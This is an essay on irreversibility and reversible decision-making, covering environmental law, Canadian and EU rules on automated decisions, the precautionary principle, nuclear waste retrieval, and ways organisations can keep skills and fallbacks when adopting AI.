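American law has used a similar idea since 1970. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects in advance, including any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources". (Congress narrowed this to federal resources in 2023.) The Act doesn't distinguish the two adjectives, but the US Forest Service's handbook does. An irreversible commitment removes a future option, for example by using up a mineral deposit. An irretrievable one loses only what the land would have produced while the commitment lasts. If a ski resort occupies a forest for thirty years, the timber from those years is irretrievable, but the decision is reversible because forestry can resume when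 the resort closes.

The same distinction applies to institutions. Congress reversed its closure of the Administrative Conference after fourteen years, but it could not recover the advice the conference would have given in that time.

The Act requires a study but lets the agency go ahead whatever the study finds, so the study's timing matters. Sunstein describes a 1989 ruling by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, in a dispute over a project in an undeveloped area. Breyer argued that officials are less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than one they have just begun, so a late study may change nothing, and judges should consider that risk when deciding whether to halt work. This is close to lock-in, because the work already done makes the project harder to stop.

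### Rules on automated decisions

Canada's federal departments must assess any automated system that makes or supports decisions about their clients. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts these systems into four levels. Level I decisions usually have "reversible and brief" effects, while Level IV decisions often have "irreversible and perpetual" effects. At the top two levels, a human must make the final decision, and a Level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. A draft revision, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the scale but changed the wording slightly.

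Departments find a system's level by filling in a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The current version, dated May 2026, has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. The questions on reversibility and duration are among the 20 about impact, which are worth up to 52 points in total. A system that scored the maximum on all 20 and zero on the rest would get 31 percent, which is Level II. Level IV starts at 76 percent, so a system can't reach it through irreversible effects alone.

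The European Union's AI Act has a similar test. Article 7, as adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission to add uses to the Act's list of high-risk AI. The Commission must consider, among other things, how easily people could correct or reverse an outcome with the available technical means. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The EU has since amended the Act for the first time, and Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) identifies new dates for the high-risk obligations as the most significant change.

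Both rules judge the effects of particular decisions. Suppose a hospital's AI misreads a scan. The mistake is easy to correct if a radiologist can reread the scan in time, and the same is true of every later scan as long as the hospital still has a radiologist. An assessor who looked at one decision at a time could therefore approve them all while the hospital lost its radiologists and, with them, its ability to correct mistakes.

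Canada's 2023 text partly covers this gap by requiring departments that use higher-level systems to plan for the system being unavailable. The 2024 draft dropped that clause, although the government's general security rules also deal with continuity planning. A better test would measure how long the department would need to do the task acceptably without the system, and whether that time is growing.

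### When irreversibility justifies extra precaution

In *What are the core ideas behind the Precautionary Principle?*, Persson (2016) defends extra precaution with a rule that the philosopher Per Sandin attributes to insurance companies. Insurers choose the option with the highest expected profit unless it could bankrupt them. Expected profit is an average, which is a good guide when a company can make up for a bad deal with later ones, but a bankrupt company can't do that.

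For example, suppose a company with $100 repeatedly bets everything it has on a 90 percent chance of doubling its money. The expected gain on each bet is 80 percent, and after ten bets the company has about $35,700 on average. But it has a 65 percent chance of ending up with nothing. The average is high only because of the 35 percent of cases in which the company wins every bet.

Persson adds that a bankruptcy can be final for the company but matter little to society, because the workers can find other jobs and the owner can start again. It would matter much more if the company made something the country could not replace. He concludes that irreversibility justifies extra precaution only when the loss is also severe and irreplaceable.

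The ability to recover deserves particular protection. Pols and Romijn point out that an irreversible harm can leave a community less able to recover from the next one. A profession can relearn a lost technique if it still has teachers and training posts. If it loses those too, every later loss becomes harder to reverse.

One objection to the precautionary principle is that its trigger is too vague, because the usual statements of the principle do not define "irreversible". Persson discusses Neil Manson's example of a dam that would kill all the native trout in a river, though people could later remove the dam and restock the river with other trout. Persson replies that the loss is irreversible if people value the native fish, but may be reversible if they only want trout to eat. He also thinks that those affected should decide how severe a loss must be to trigger the principle. That is fair,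 but regulators have nothing to enforce until those people decide.

People who agree on the facts and values can still disagree about which choice is cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. Scientists have three theories about what will happen. The death of the lake counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to animals as a loss of 5.

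| Choice | If the chemical saves the lake | If the lake recovers anyway | If the lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

The maximin rule selects the option whose worst outcome is less bad, which here is to do nothing. The minimax regret rule is based on how far each outcome falls short of the best one possible in the same circumstances. It selects the option with the smaller maximum shortfall, which here is to add the chemical. Both rules are meant for people who can't estimate probabilities, and both have defenders who consider them precautionary.

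The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would use maximin only when four conditions hold: people can't reliably estimate the probabilities, they care little about gains beyond the minimum they can guarantee, the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. The condition about gains is the hardest for AI to meet, because people would care a great deal about the gains from a system that could save thousands of patients.

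Critics also object that both action and inaction can have irreversible effects. Sunstein notes that cutting fossil fuel use may increase the use of nuclear power, which has its own irreversible risks. In an American case, a court order against a logging road could have stopped workers from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread. If a patient dies while a hospital waits for better evidence about its AI, that death is truly irreversible.

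Persson replies with the example of a pesticide that kills a dangerous parasite but damages the ecosystem. He argues that the precautionary principle calls for spending more to protect both human health and the environment than a cost-benefit analysis would recommend, without ranking one above the other. For instance, people might spray only at certain times of year. This works when a compromise exists. Otherwise, people have to compare how likely, how severe and how long-lasting the losses on each side would be. A hospital can end a delay as soon as it has the evidence, but losing a profession could cause deaths for decades.

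Trivial losses can be irreversible, like losing a wisdom tooth in Sunstein's example, so Persson also requires the loss to be severe. Some permanent changes are welcome, such as the eradication of smallpox.

Sunstein also considers the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that future generations will probably be richer, so poorer people today should not pay to solve their problems. This is a good reason to leave them some costly reversals, but not a truly irreversible loss, because extra money would not help them undo it.

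For irreversible social changes, Pols and Romijn recommend the safe minimum standard, a rule that the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed in 1952 for natural resources. It requires people to keep enough of a species or resource for it to recover, unless the cost is unacceptably high. Applied to a skill, the rule would allow a hospital to use AI to read nearly all its scans, as long as enough people somewhere could still read scans and train others.

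### Deciding before the harms are known

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem that affects all precautionary rules, now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, society has adapted to it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem. He advised decision-makers to assume that they might be wrong, look actively for mistakes, and favour options where a mistake would do little harm and be quick and easy to correct. A hospital that followed this advice might introduce AI in one department first and test every year how well its doctors work without it.

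The drawback of this advice is that the most flexible option may not be the best one. A city that refused to build a metro because nobody could move the tunnels would have to rely on buses. Collingridge's dilemma doesn't explain every late response. Persson cites a 2001 report by the European Environment Agency, *Late lessons from early warnings*, on cases such as asbestos, benzene and leaded petrol. In these cases, governments had evidence of harm long before they acted, but waited for conclusive proof.

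Persson thinks they borrowed that habit from science, where accepting a false claim is usually worse than overlooking a true one. For a regulator, the reverse may be true. If doctors' unaided scores start to fall, a false alarm might lead a hospital to run some unnecessary training, while a missed warning could leave it without the teachers it needs to rebuild those skills.

### Retrievable nuclear waste

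Engineers and governments have tried hard to make the burial of nuclear waste reversible. The most radioactive waste stays dangerous for 5,000 to 200,000 years, depending on how the fuel is used and treated. The usual plan is to put it several hundred metres underground and seal the tunnels, so that safety won't depend on guards. But later generations may find a leak, a better treatment, or a use for the old fuel.

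Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, considers a technology reversible if people can stop its further development and use and can also undo its unwanted results. Storing nuclear waste so that it can be retrieved serves the second purpose. American rules require operators to be able to remove the waste for up to 50 years after they start to bury it. France requires its planned repository to be reversible for at least a century. A 2017 German law requires a design that allows people to recover the containers for 500 years after the repository closes.

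The Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the OECD, divides the underground disposal of nuclear waste into stages. Workers place a container in an open underground chamber, then seal the chamber, that section of the repository, and finally the shafts to the surface. Each stage makes the waste harder to retrieve and reduces the need for human care. A government can pause before each stage and decide whether to continue.

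The choice that is easiest to reverse is not always the safest. While a repository stays open, staff must pump out water, maintain the tunnels, and guard against thieves looking for plutonium. If a war drove the staff away, an open repository would be more dangerous than a sealed one.

The Asse II salt mine in Germany shows what can happen without such planning. Between 1967 and 1978, workers put about 126,000 containers of low- and medium-level waste there, with no intention of removing them. Groundwater has been leaking into the mine for decades, and in 2013 the German parliament ordered the waste's removal. In 2020, the operator planned to begin removal in 2033, after spending more than 3 billion euros on preparations. Even this burial could be reversed at high cost, at least while engineers could still reach the waste. Designing for retrieval would mainly have made removal cheaper and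 safer.

The American programme planned for retrieving the waste but had no second site ready if the first was abandoned. In 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The government spent about $15 billion there before the Obama administration halted the project in 2010. Most of the waste is still at the power stations that produced it. Bergen also uses the American history to identify policy mistakes that lead to lock-in.

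### Keeping a way back from AI

An organisation that adopts AI can keep a return affordable in several ways. They protect against different losses, so one can't simply replace another.

| Measure | Loss it mainly guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Regular practice without AI | Costly reversal that grows as skills fade | Slower work |
| Retained experts and apprenticeships | Practical irreversibility when too few people can teach, and true irreversibility for unrecorded techniques | Salaries and training posts |
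| A working fallback system | Costly reversal, and harm during a sudden failure | Maintenance of a second system |
| Exit drills | Practical irreversibility that nobody has noticed | Lower output during the drill |
| Portable data | Costly reversal when changing supplier | Conversion and common formats |
| Archived models | True irreversibility for a particular AI system | Secure storage and suitable computers |

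**Regular practice without AI** has some support from aviation. In 2014 the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation turned off. The pilots' manual control was mostly sound, even when they rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of the plane's position and working out which instrument had failed. Practice should therefore include the judgement a machine normally supplies. For example, a radiologist could write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, so the patient still benefits from both.

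A rule that people work without AI one day a week reduces output more when AI speeds up the work more. Suppose a radiologist reads 50 scans a day alone and 60 with AI. Working alone one day a week reduces the weekly total from 300 to 290, or about 3 percent. If AI raised the daily number to 500, the same rule would reduce the total by 18 percent, so employers would be most tempted to drop it when AI was most useful. No long trial has yet shown how much practice prevents deskilling from AI, and in one model, practicing one day a week preserved less than a third of full capability. The rule would also need checks, since some programmers in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies used AI after being told not to.

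The historical evidence is stronger for **retaining experts and apprenticeships**. Britain let much of its submarine design workforce go after the Vanguard class, then needed help from the American firm Electric Boat to build the Astute class, whose first boat entered service several years late. A 2007 study of American submarine designers by RAND, a research institute, found that keeping a core group through a gap in orders would cost less than rebuilding the workforce later.

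The group need not be large. In the earlier example, a hospital with two experts needed up to eight years to train the 20 radiologists it required. With five experts, it would take four years. If careers last 30 years, keeping five experts requires only one new recruit every six years. But a single hospital might not have enough scans to keep them in practice. A national centre could serve many hospitals, which should share its costs because they would all benefit.

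A working fallback can be much smaller than the system it replaces. The US Federal Aviation Administration has been closing about a third of its old radio beacons for aircraft because most pilots now use satellite navigation. It chose which beacons to keep so that a plane that loses its satellite signal over the mainland should be within 100 nautical miles of an airport where it can land without one. This sets a safe minimum by stating clearly what has to keep working. South Korea's decision to keep its Loran-C stations also shows the benefit of a fallback. For a hospital, the equivalent might be enough staff and equipment to handle emergency scans while routine ones wait.

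**Exit drills** test whether the other measures work. A hospital could have its staff work without its AI for a day, keeping the system running in the background in case of danger, and record which tasks failed. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, already requires banks to have tested plans for leaving the technology suppliers that support their critical functions.

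The evidence for drills is mostly indirect. In May 2021, criminals encrypted much of the Irish health service's computer network, and hospitals lost access to the system that stored their scans. Staff went back to paper and cancelled many appointments, and it took about four months to restore all the servers. The doctors still had their skills, so the main problem was missing records and equipment. A drill might have revealed some of these weaknesses earlier. But a one-day drill without AI can't show whether an organisation could manage for a year, or whether it will still have people who can teach the necessary skills in ten years.

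**Portable data** helps an organisation change suppliers. Since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to let customers take their data elsewhere, and from January 2027 it bans switching charges. There is good evidence that portability weakens lock-in. When American businesses gained the right in 1993 to keep their toll-free numbers after changing phone companies, AT&T and MCI cut their prices. But a hospital that moves its records from one AI supplier to another is no closer to reading scans without AI. Portability helps with that only if staff can also open the records without the supplier's software.

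**Archived models** protect against the loss of a particular system. A company that deletes a trained AI model can't recreate it exactly unless it has kept the data and every detail of the training. Storage is cheap. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about one terabyte at one byte per parameter. Running the model requires far more expensive computers, and the company must also protect the archive from theft. Canada's directive requires departments to safeguard every released version of the software they use for automated decisions. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days after complaints. It could do this because it still had the model. An archive could give people an older AI they trust, but it doesn't preserve their own skills.

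All these measures are easy to cut, because a fallback nobody needed this year looks like a waste of money. Sunstein notes that people sometimes benefit from limiting their own future choices, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. A legislature could similarly commit money to training posts for twenty years, giving up some control over later budgets to keep a more important option open. But a later legislature can usually stop the funding, as Congress did with the Office of Technology Assessment.
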